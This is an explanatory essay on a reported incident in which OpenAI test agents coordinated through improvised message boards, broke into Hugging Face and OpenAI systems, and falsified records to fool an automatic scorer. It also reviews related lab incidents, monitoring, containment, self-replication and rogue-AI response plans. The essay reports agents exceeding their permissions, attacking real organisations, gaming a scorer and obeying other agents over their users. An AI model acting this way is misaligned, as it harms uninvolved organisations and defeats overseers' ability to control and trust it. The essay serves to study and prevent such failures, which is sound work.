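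On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI, the staff on call traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the service as an improvised message board, and advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

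On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board, and more than 50 agents were using it within hours. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face logins left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The agents then took full control of a cluster of machines on OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's security monitoring caught this on 19 July.

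According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Tests that were connected to the real world

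*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares this case with incidents at Anthropic and Google, relying partly on press reports. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. An outside company's test environment mistakenly had internet access, although the instructions described an offline simulation. In one incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public index during what should have been a simulated attack. An internal research model behaved better, stopping once it recognised that its target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because its first review left out some sessions.

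Google's case is similar but less well documented. In May the testing company Irregular ran Google's Gemini model in an environment with an unintended route to the internet, and Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations. Google said that the model took the systems to be part of the test and stopped in all three cases, though it was already inside by then. Google reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. The public record consists of statements to journalists, which outsiders can't check.

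AISI ran one of its cybersecurity tests with internet access on and safeguards off. It counted 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Case | What the containment plan assumed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could install software without reaching the internet or each other, and staff would stop a run that misbehaved | Agents used the installation service for both, and staff let a run continue after an alarm |
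| Anthropic (the first three incidents) | The test environment was offline | It was online, and some models treated real systems as part of the exercise |
| Google | The test environment was closed | It had a route to the internet, and the model misjudged which systems were in scope |
| AISI | Agents with internet access would keep to the task | In 10 runs they did not |

Only OpenAI's agents had to break out of their containment. In the Anthropic and Google cases, someone had left a way out open, and the remaining protection was the model's judgement about which targets were real. That judgement comes from training, so a plan that depends on it relies on alignment, even if sandboxes are the only protection described in its documents.

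OpenAI separated the runs from each other less securely than it isolated them from the internet. The agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get online, but they started the first message board just by using the shared login that OpenAI had given them, on a service that did not keep its users apart. OpenAI had considered what each agent could reach through the service, but apparently not what the agents could reach through it together.

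### An attack that could not improve the score

The first explanation of the attack was that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported this in July and added that the agents may not have considered it cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious.

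Wijk and colleagues found that within about four hours the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any ExploitGym task. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them if they had cheated. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because records of other ExploitGym runs there might show how the scorer worked.

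OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed. All their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

OpenAI's account has a somewhat different emphasis, describing looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. In Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as the full investigation, the most common reason that agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer, and another was to find solutions to particular tasks. The scorer explanation also fits better with OpenAI's report that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, since an agent that only wanted the flag had no reason to continue.

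The impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. Before it, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the ExploitGym researchers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, which made an unsolved task nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given its most persistent agents a great deal of time, and many of them had no legitimate way to use it.

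### Did the agents form a swarm?

The agents exchanged information and divided work, so they clearly formed a swarm. It is less clear how far the swarm acted as a unit. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that the agents "built an organization" with a sprawling hierarchy, and there is good evidence for part of this.

The agent that started the July board passed its work to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of them further. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the newer agent, directly or through others. When one agent posted a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other projects to use it. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% joined the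 attack.

The agents also filled in for each other, which is one sign that a group is acting as a single agent. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and took over when no one objected. When the first agent returned, it thanked its replacement and resumed its role.

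Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would help the rest of the group learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

But the board was also disorderly. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply, and went ahead. The main coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Some agents read the board and refused to join, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Work on Hugging Face fell sharply after the runs of the attack's main coordinators ended, though disappointing results may also explain this.

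The agents seem to have been something between an organisation and a crowd. Their motive helps to explain why so many cooperated with nobody in charge. A way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, whereas the solution to one task helps only the agents with that task.

Deleting such a group's board may not stop it. OpenAI accidentally wiped the first board in early July, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. Agents had been using such boards during the training of the internal model, and OpenAI thinks the habit began when models were trained to work together through an official tool. Training then reinforced it. The tendency to build boards was probably in the weights, so the agents could easily replace one that was deleted.

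### Newport's prompt loops

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that what people call an agent swarm is "a prompt management strategy". As an agent repeats its loop, he explained, the record of past steps grows and clutters the prompt, so the agent hands some steps to secondary loops that start with a clean prompt.

That describes many commercial coding agents well, but not this case. Several readers objected that OpenAI had run thousands of separate agents on separate tasks, and that these agents had found each other. On 1 September Newport added a correction, writing that the METR report implied many hundreds of independent loops with little or perhaps no delegation to secondary ones. He also wrote that the model had reportedly been tuned for cooperation, so one might have expected some communication between the loops.

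The correction removes most of his argument against the word "swarm", because he had explained delegation inside one task, whereas the incident involved cooperation between tasks. He had already called the messages between unrelated loops the most unexpected part of the incident. But his point about training still matters. A reader quoted OpenAI's statement that the research model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". If so, it is misleading to say the cooperation appeared from nowhere, because the model did what it had learned to do, though in a place where its developers didn't want it.

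Newport also warned against trusting the agents' written reasoning. Models sometimes produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer, and they are trained on a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines. This is a serious objection to the most dramatic quotations, but a less serious one to the main findings, because assignments, handovers and break-ins are actions that can be checked without relying on what an agent wrote about itself. The finding about motive depends more on the written reasoning, although the agents' days of work on the scorer also support it.

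Wijk and colleagues point out another weakness in their evidence for coordination. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The team worries that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

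### Can software with a fixed objective go rogue?

Many people dislike the word "rogue" because it suggests a machine that has turned against its owners. They argue that OpenAI's agents pursued the objective they were given by every available route, and were no more rogue than a chess program that sacrifices its queen. Raftari complains that the term "rogue AI" gives engineers little guidance, and notes that stubborn pursuit of a narrow goal can alone cause severe harm.

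The finding about motive supports this view in one respect. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators saw little interest in deceiving people. The agents tried hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries, but they nearly always did this to fool the automatic scorer. In one of the worst exceptions Greenblatt mentions, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description.

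The word "fixed" is harder to defend. OpenAI had given each agent one task, but many ended up working on something else. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another considered an experiment whose results would reach the board only after its own run had ended, and called it "altruistic". It would be hard to explain why agents volunteered for such experiments if each was only maximising its own score. This may be partly because many volunteers thought seeing the flag had already disqualified them, so they had nothing to lose. Other agents put their own results first. The agent that invented this kind of experiment dropped its own version shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

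The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task, in the sense that they repeatedly said so in their reasoning. One noted that the user had asked it to exploit a test target, not Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. A chess program has no comparable step, because another program's approval does not change the rules of chess.

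"Rogue" is accurate if it means the agents knowingly acted outside their permissions, but misleading if it means they had a hostile plan of their own. The verbs are less of a problem. One of Newport's readers defended ordinary words such as "goal" and "believe" because they lead to predictions. For example, the agents probably would not have done most of what they did if they had not believed that the scorer would check their methods. Somebody could test this by running the same agents with an accurate description of the scorer, though OpenAI has locked away the main model.

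### Basic precautions and hard problems

Many cybersecurity practitioners found the incident unremarkable. According to an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they saw it as a failure to adopt basic security precautions, and much of the technology industry outside AI blames ineptitude and negligence.

OpenAI's own reports provide the best evidence for this. OpenAI gave many workloads the same login and let supposedly isolated agents use a service that was connected to the internet. It monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. There were also warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

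That estimate may overstate how well the system works, since OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. Some of what the agents did was also sophisticated. They found and combined previously unreported flaws in two companies' systems, and Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test, also failed to keep them out. Ordinary precautions would very likely have prevented this attack, but that doesn't show they would stop a more capable group.

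AI as Normal Technology takes roughly this position. The essay argues that known control methods would have prevented the incident, but that securing AI agents is not a solved problem and companies will have to keep investing as the agents improve. It says an extra dollar would probably do more good if developers spent it on control from outside the model than on alignment, and it calls for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. It also acknowledges that its writers had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

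The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) are less hopeful about security and say better controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The finding about motive gives them some support, because the agents were stuck on tasks they could not solve and no instruction or reward made it acceptable to stop. A tighter sandbox would have left that pressure in place. Better task design, such as checking that a task is solvable, would have reduced it with little effort, though it is debatable whether such a check counts as security, alignment or just competent testing.

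One reassuring argument in the AI as Normal Technology essay seems weaker than the rest. The essay argues that the behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their traces, which fits its expectation of gradual change. But these agents were mostly not trying to hide from people, so their clumsiness shows little about how well they could have hidden if they had taken human investigators into account as much as they did the scorer.

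### Why there is no rate for ordinary use

AISI recorded such cases in 10 of 122 runs (8%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. This rate is an estimate for AISI's test, which ran with safeguards off. It doesn't carry over to ordinary uses, such as a customer asking an agent to fix an invoice, because the tools and instructions are different.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. If 5% of agents misbehaved in the original setup, fewer than 0.05% would do so in the ChatGPT setup. Both setups ran the same hacking tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work such as processing invoices.

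The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not act independently either. They all used the same board, and most joined the attack because others already had, so statistically the attack is closer to one observation than to 700. The attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board and at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started, but neither figure is the chance that an agent on its own would attack a company.

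Anthropic's figures show three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one in 47,000. That rate is misleadingly low because it includes sessions without a live connection, which could not have produced an incident of this kind however badly the model behaved. A more useful rate would count only connected sessions. The incident count was also incomplete, as the fourth incident showed.

Even a low failure rate could mean serious incidents every day. If customers start ten million tasks a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, that is ten incidents a day. To estimate the actual rate, somebody has to record both the incidents in ordinary use and the number of tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would roughly cover the count of incidents, but not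 the count of tasks.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how far the industry is from that. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could study, agreed with them on seven questions and could remove non-public information from their report. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice with more data, and they say their report mentions every redaction important to their conclusions. But almost everything known about the events before July and the takeover of OpenAI's own machines comes from the company's account.

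### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first had to find everything that was still running, and it needed more than a week to be sure which copies of its own model were in use. It removed the software installation service from its research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections from research workloads. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of internal models and secured their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that had been getting little traffic.

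OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default, since the run in June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns that need no human decision.

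OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying riskier methods, to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and to stay within their permissions when they come across a useful login. These changes address the causes of the attack quite directly, but they are alignment measures, and the board seems to have been an unintended side effect of training.

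Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. According to Raftari, it then added classifiers that block suspicious actions and alert staff during a test. It now checks the environment before a test begins, states explicitly which targets are in scope, and makes sure the tasks can be solved. The environment check would have caught the mistake behind its three original incidents.

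OpenAI's new monitoring depends on the monitor recognising malicious actions. One of the assistants that Wijk and colleagues used described the misleading code submission without making clear that it was malicious, and another suggested that the concern might be overstated because the other agents had approved the plan. These assistants were not OpenAI's monitors, and better instructions improved the results, but a monitor from the same family as the model it watches may be similarly lenient.

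*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do, and that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. The delays in detecting two incidents support this argument. The first note on OpenAI's message board was 68 days old when the company's monitoring led it to the full story. Anthropic's January incident came to light in September, and only because somebody went back to the sessions that the first review had skipped. During the board's first two weeks, the barrier to the internet was still holding because the agents had not yet used the service to get online, but agents that OpenAI believed to be working alone were already asking each other for help.

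## What could be done about a system that is already outside its container?

During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could still shut down the models behind the agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. A developer loses that option once a copy of the weights is running on somebody else's machines. Responders then have to find the copies, stop them, and confirm that none are left.

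They may also start late. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical research agent that copies its weights to outside servers over several weeks. By the time researchers notice unusual activity and try to isolate the agent, several copies are already running outside.

### Finding the copies and knowing when to stop looking

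Suppose the billing company runs a model with published weights on its own servers, and one of its agents has started copies on rented machines elsewhere. The company can take its first steps without knowing how many copies there are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancelling the agents' logins, blocking outgoing connections, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. These measures help even if nobody has located the fault, but the company can only apply them to things it controls, such as logins it issued, and not to a server that belongs to someone else.

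To stop the outside copies, the company has to know where they are and persuade the owners of the machines they run on to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. Nobody has the authority to stop all of them, and their actions can still be traced to the organisation that first deployed them.

The company must also clean its own systems. If it replaces the model but keeps the shared notes, the new agents will read what the old ones wrote. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore recommends rebuilding memories, tools and startup instructions from trusted sources, and preventing restored machines from copying the old data back from neighbouring machines.

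Investigators need to know how many copies exist to know when to stop looking. Suppose there are 200 copies, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will miss ten on average, and the chance that they find all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.97% chance of finding each one. If the number of copies doubles every day, one missed copy becomes 200 again in less than eight days.

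The investigators would not know that there were 200, either. They could estimate the total the way ecologists count fish, by searching twice and comparing the results. If one search finds 80 copies, a separate search finds 60, and 40 are in both, the estimate is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. The two searches found 100 different copies between them, so about 20 are still missing. This works if all copies are equally easy to find and the searches are independent. A copy that hides well will probably escape both searches, and the estimate will then be too low. The method is therefore much better for stray software than for an adversary that is trying to hide.

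It is uncertain whether current systems could survive like this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust against people trying to shut them down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives acquiring more computing power as one possible purpose of such a deployment.

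Surviving outside the company is harder in some ways. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a small open-weight model copied itself across test machines, but the most capable models may need far more hardware. For example, five terabytes of weights would fill eight servers with 640 gigabytes of fast memory each. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that loss of control would require a system to use a combination of abilities over long periods in the real world, which the systems of the time could not do. That judgement should already be reconsidered, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later kept up a complicated joint effort for days. The attack does not show that they could have continued without OpenAI's computers.

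### A classification of loss-of-control incidents

Most work on AI safety is about preventing such an escape. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University tries to plan for what comes afterwards. He matches types of incident to types of response, building on a classification in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). He defines loss of control narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

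His classification first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. People need a plan for regaining control in the first kind. No response plan will help in the second, and the only useful work is to change the world beforehand so that recovering from the same incident would be extremely costly rather than impossible.

At the second level, Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control, while in an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems and institutions interact. For example, several AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene, or a society may become too dependent on AI to switch it off.

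He then sorts adversarial incidents by how capable the system is and how deeply it has spread into infrastructure. A very capable system that has only just escaped is still vulnerable, because it depends on a few machines that people can identify. In a swarm of weak agents scattered over many devices, each agent is easy to defeat, but there are too many to find. The worst case is a capable system that is also entrenched. For accidental incidents, he replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems are connected.

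The third level matches each cause to containment measures in three classes of severity.

| Class | Scale of the response | Adversarial cause | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a joint international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing power |
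| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out the chance of a false alarm and the chance that the measure fails. It also matters how much harm is still to come, because a shutdown cannot undo past harm. A better rule would be to act if

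*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *q* is the probability that the measure stops it, *H* is the harm still to come and *C* is the harm the measure does. If officials are 50% sure of the threat and the measure has a 20% chance of working, the harm prevented would have to be more than ten times the harm done.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

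Suppose the billing company's agent and a supplier's agent get into a loop where every message about an invoice produces two replies. By the twentieth round, they are sending 2^20, or about a million, messages per round. If the company caps the traffic at 1,000 messages a round, the loop stops at the tenth round, when the number of messages would reach 2^10 = 1,024. Nobody has to decide which agent is at fault, count the copies or work out anyone's intentions. An engineer can then change one rule and reconnect the two agents.

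The same cap would be much less useful against a hostile system, which could learn the limit and send 999 messages. Even if the cap did stop it, reconnecting it the next morning would let it try again. This is why Gruetzemacher wants escalation to last until somebody has verified the result, and why escalation is far more expensive. He expects little political resistance to circuit-breakers, since power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. He adds that a circuit-breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. He also considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would be catastrophic, so the bottom right cell of his table is the least convincing.

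The two causes may be hard to tell apart. Gruetzemacher counts unplanned coordination among agents as accidental, reasoning that an accident ends when people disconnect the systems. The Hugging Face agents had no hostile plan of their own, but they soon had a new message board after OpenAI wiped the first. A circuit-breaker that disconnects such agents once may therefore not be enough.

There may also be a human behind the attack. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* found that working out who or what was responsible was key to shaping the international response. There is a government to negotiate with if a state directed the attack through AI agents, but not if the system escaped.

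Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and says a response should still work if both are poor. This may be true for circuit-breakers, but escalation depends on verification, because without it officials would not know when to turn the power back on.

He calls the period after containment "threat neutralization". When the cause is an accident, this can mean just removing the mechanism the agents used to coordinate. A hostile system might have left inactive copies that restart when the restrictions end, so lifting the restrictions too early would mean having to contain it again. The safest remedy he describes is to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts that anyone would do either short of a near-existential disaster.

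### RAND's last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked at the extreme end of this range. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that it threatened human well-being and the survival of the US government. He considered only options that might have a global effect and that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and alone. The three options were damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

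None of the three requires a list of the copies, which is why the first two are so disruptive. If investigators know that a system is in one data centre, they can cut the power to that building, but if they have no idea where it is, they have to disable everything it might be using.

The electromagnetic pulse would do enormous damage to power supplies and communications. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land strongly enough might take about 150 nuclear detonations. For the attack to make sense, it would have to disable enough electronics in real buildings, which nobody can know without trying it, and hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating against what would look like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold.

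An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the machinery that runs much infrastructure. It would work only if many organisations cooperated, a lot of them outside the United States, and the AI could not find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only slow or stop the system's spread. People would still have to remove it from every machine and organise that work without the internet.

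The AI tools would do less damage if they worked. One kind would spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue system needs, and another would search for the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer calls both speculative. The second kind must be strong enough to defeat the rogue system. It must also stay under human control, because otherwise there would be two systems to contain. Vermeer suspects that a tool may not be able to meet both conditions. It would have one advantage, which is that its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to find computing power wherever it could.

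Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, would use these tools in a different order. Vermeer's example of a layered strategy starts with the AI hunting tools, then shuts down the internet, and keeps the pulse for last. Gruetzemacher would cut off infrastructure first, because that stops the spread faster, and then use the hunting tools to remove what remains. But a hunting tool cannot search machines it can no longer reach, so any plan that combines the two has to leave defenders some access to them.

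Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread globally, and that preventing such a spread is therefore most important. His conclusion is limited because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and assumed that countries had not coordinated before the crisis. With prior agreements, many countries could act locally at the same time, which he thinks would be more promising than one country acting alone.

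Some of that preparation is fairly ordinary. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls for dedicated teams and resources placed in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to help protect model weights, which would be worth doing anyway to guard against human thieves.

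### Could safeguards hold against a superintelligence?

Vermeer is more hopeful about defending particular targets. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that people can build dependable safeguards even against an AI far more intelligent than they are. A superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory, and engineers could base safeguards on those limits, as they already do in cryptography.

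In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add defences, ending with a one-time pad. Suppose the message is a single bit, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Alice and Bob secretly share the result of a coin toss, and Alice reverses the bit before sending it if the coin landed heads. If AIvan sees a 1, the message is "yes" if the coin landed tails and "no" if it landed heads. Both are equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the message from the bit, however intelligent he is. A longer message needs a new coin toss for every bit.

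AIvan could still get around the mathematics by asking Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this, but they argue that persuasion is uncertain and might be noticed, and that requiring several people to agree makes it harder. Yudkowsky won three of his five games, so suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one official. If five officials must all agree and their decisions are independent, its chance falls to 0.6^5, or about 8%. As with layered safeguards, most of that gain disappears if one argument works on all five officials. The AI could also keep trying, so somebody has to report an early attempt and others have to act on the report.

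Critics reply that ordinary humans have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. Critics also doubt that people would have years to test and revise their defences if AI improved quickly. There is also a great deal to defend, including weapons, water, food, power stations and cars, and much of it is controlled by people who do not believe in the threat.

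I think the hypothesis is plausible for a single, well-defined asset and much less so for the world as a whole. A one-time pad can keep a message secret from any adversary, but it cannot keep a city supplied with water. Unlike a sandbox, though, this kind of defence protects the target from any AI, including one that a criminal runs or that has escaped from another laboratory. Gruetzemacher builds on the same idea by proposing that robots stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and that large power systems have physical switches that people control and no software can override. These measures would make it more likely that people could still stop an escaped system, although they would not catch it.

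Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter a hostile AI from trying. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that deterrence makes sense here, because an uncontrolled AI may not respond to sanctions or threats of retaliation. They disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of deterrence. Strong defences make an attack less likely to succeed, which may deter even a system that does not fear punishment. But Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks, so it could attack even with poor odds.

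### Would one escaped system be enough?

Pessimists think that a single superintelligent system outside human control would eventually be fatal, because it could copy itself and wait for the best time to act, while its opponents would have to find every copy. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an analysis by METR, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring computing power equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers, and argued that hidden clusters of computers would make a shutdown impractical.

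A participant in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., has described how the players failed to contain an AI. The exercise was based on AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. When the AI openly went rogue, they had the servers unplugged internationally, but locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else.

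The exercise is useful for finding gaps in a plan. These players had a plan for switching off the known servers but apparently none for finding the rest, and they had also switched off the AI systems that might have helped them search. The exercise provides almost no evidence about how likely the defeat was. No real AI had to survive on those computers, and the outcome depended on the players' beliefs about superintelligence. A group that believed large models need conspicuous amounts of hardware might have made the same moves and declared victory. The account also comes from one participant and describes one game.

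The optimistic view is that an escaped system would face other AI systems working for people who have far more money and hardware than it does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has discussed a version of this view called the strategy-stealing assumption. If aligned AI systems are as capable as the rogue one, they can copy any strategy it uses to gain influence, so the side that starts with more resources should keep its lead.

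The defenders' advantage in computing power lasts only if both sides grow at about the same rate. If the defenders start with 1,000 times as much as the rogue system and both double theirs every six months, the ratio never changes. If the rogue system instead doubles its computing power every month because it ignores the law, it catches up in about a year. The defenders can prevent this if they notice and act within that year. Such growth may also be impossible if the supply of suitable hardware is limited.

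The argument is also about resources, but an attacker may not need many. A system that can release a pathogen could do terrible harm without owning most of the world's computers. To match its speed, defenders may have to let their own AI systems act without human approval, which creates a new control problem. It is reasonable to doubt that people should accept that trade for every small escape.

The optimistic case is also weaker if the adversary is every deployed copy of a model rather than a single instance. If only one instance goes wrong, other copies may be able to help find it. But if the fault is in the weights, the other copies share it, and a government that sends them after the escaped system could be adding to the number of systems it has to stop. Having some capable defenders built on different models would be safer.

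An escaped system might survive without taking over, though. A group of mediocre agents might be as hard to eradicate as a network of criminal hackers, and no more dangerous. Governments would then have to keep finding and removing them for years, which would be expensive but wouldn't call for shutting down the internet.

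## Does Cold War strategy offer a model for containing AI?

Governments that had to keep an escaped AI system in check for years would face a problem similar to the one American officials faced after 1945. Those officials could not remove the Soviet government at an acceptable cost, so they tried to limit its influence and wait. Writers on AI have borrowed the word "containment" from that period, along with ideas from nuclear strategy. The comparison depends on how closely an AI system resembles the Soviet Union, because the original policy was based on a detailed picture of that particular opponent.

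### Kennan's Soviet Union

In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram about the Soviet leaders. He turned its argument into a policy in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), a magazine article he signed "X".

He described a government with a single will, in which only the men at the top could change course. Everyone below them kept going, like a wound-up toy car, until something stopped them. A foreign diplomat could not hope to persuade these officials, who would at best pass his words upwards.

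The Soviet leaders were also patient, because under their ideology they expected capitalism to fall anyway, at no set date. They would retreat from superior force and try somewhere else. Kennan thought this made them easier to deal with than Hitler in some ways, but also harder, because a single defeat would not discourage them. He recommended steady counter-pressure, without threats that would make a retreat humiliating.

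Kennan expected time to favour the West. The Soviet population was exhausted, and the country produced steel but had no proper road network. The only transfer of power so far, from Lenin to Stalin, had taken 12 years to settle and cost millions of lives. He admitted he could not prove the system was decaying, but he thought frustration would eventually make it break up or mellow. He asked his readers to imagine ten to fifteen years of containment, but the Soviet Union lasted another 44 years.

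Kennan wanted to contain the Soviet Union until its aims changed. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the historian John Lewis Gaddis describes the goal as persuading Soviet leaders to change their behaviour until there was nothing left to contain. Sandboxing an AI model has no such built-in endpoint, because a model's weights do not change just because it has been confined for years.

### Strongpoints and perimeters

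Kennan wrote in his "X" article that the United States should confront the Soviets "at every point" where they encroached, which sounds like a promise to defend everything. Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, counts the article among the most controversial documents of the Cold War. Kennan later regretted leaving the geographic limits vague, according to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*.

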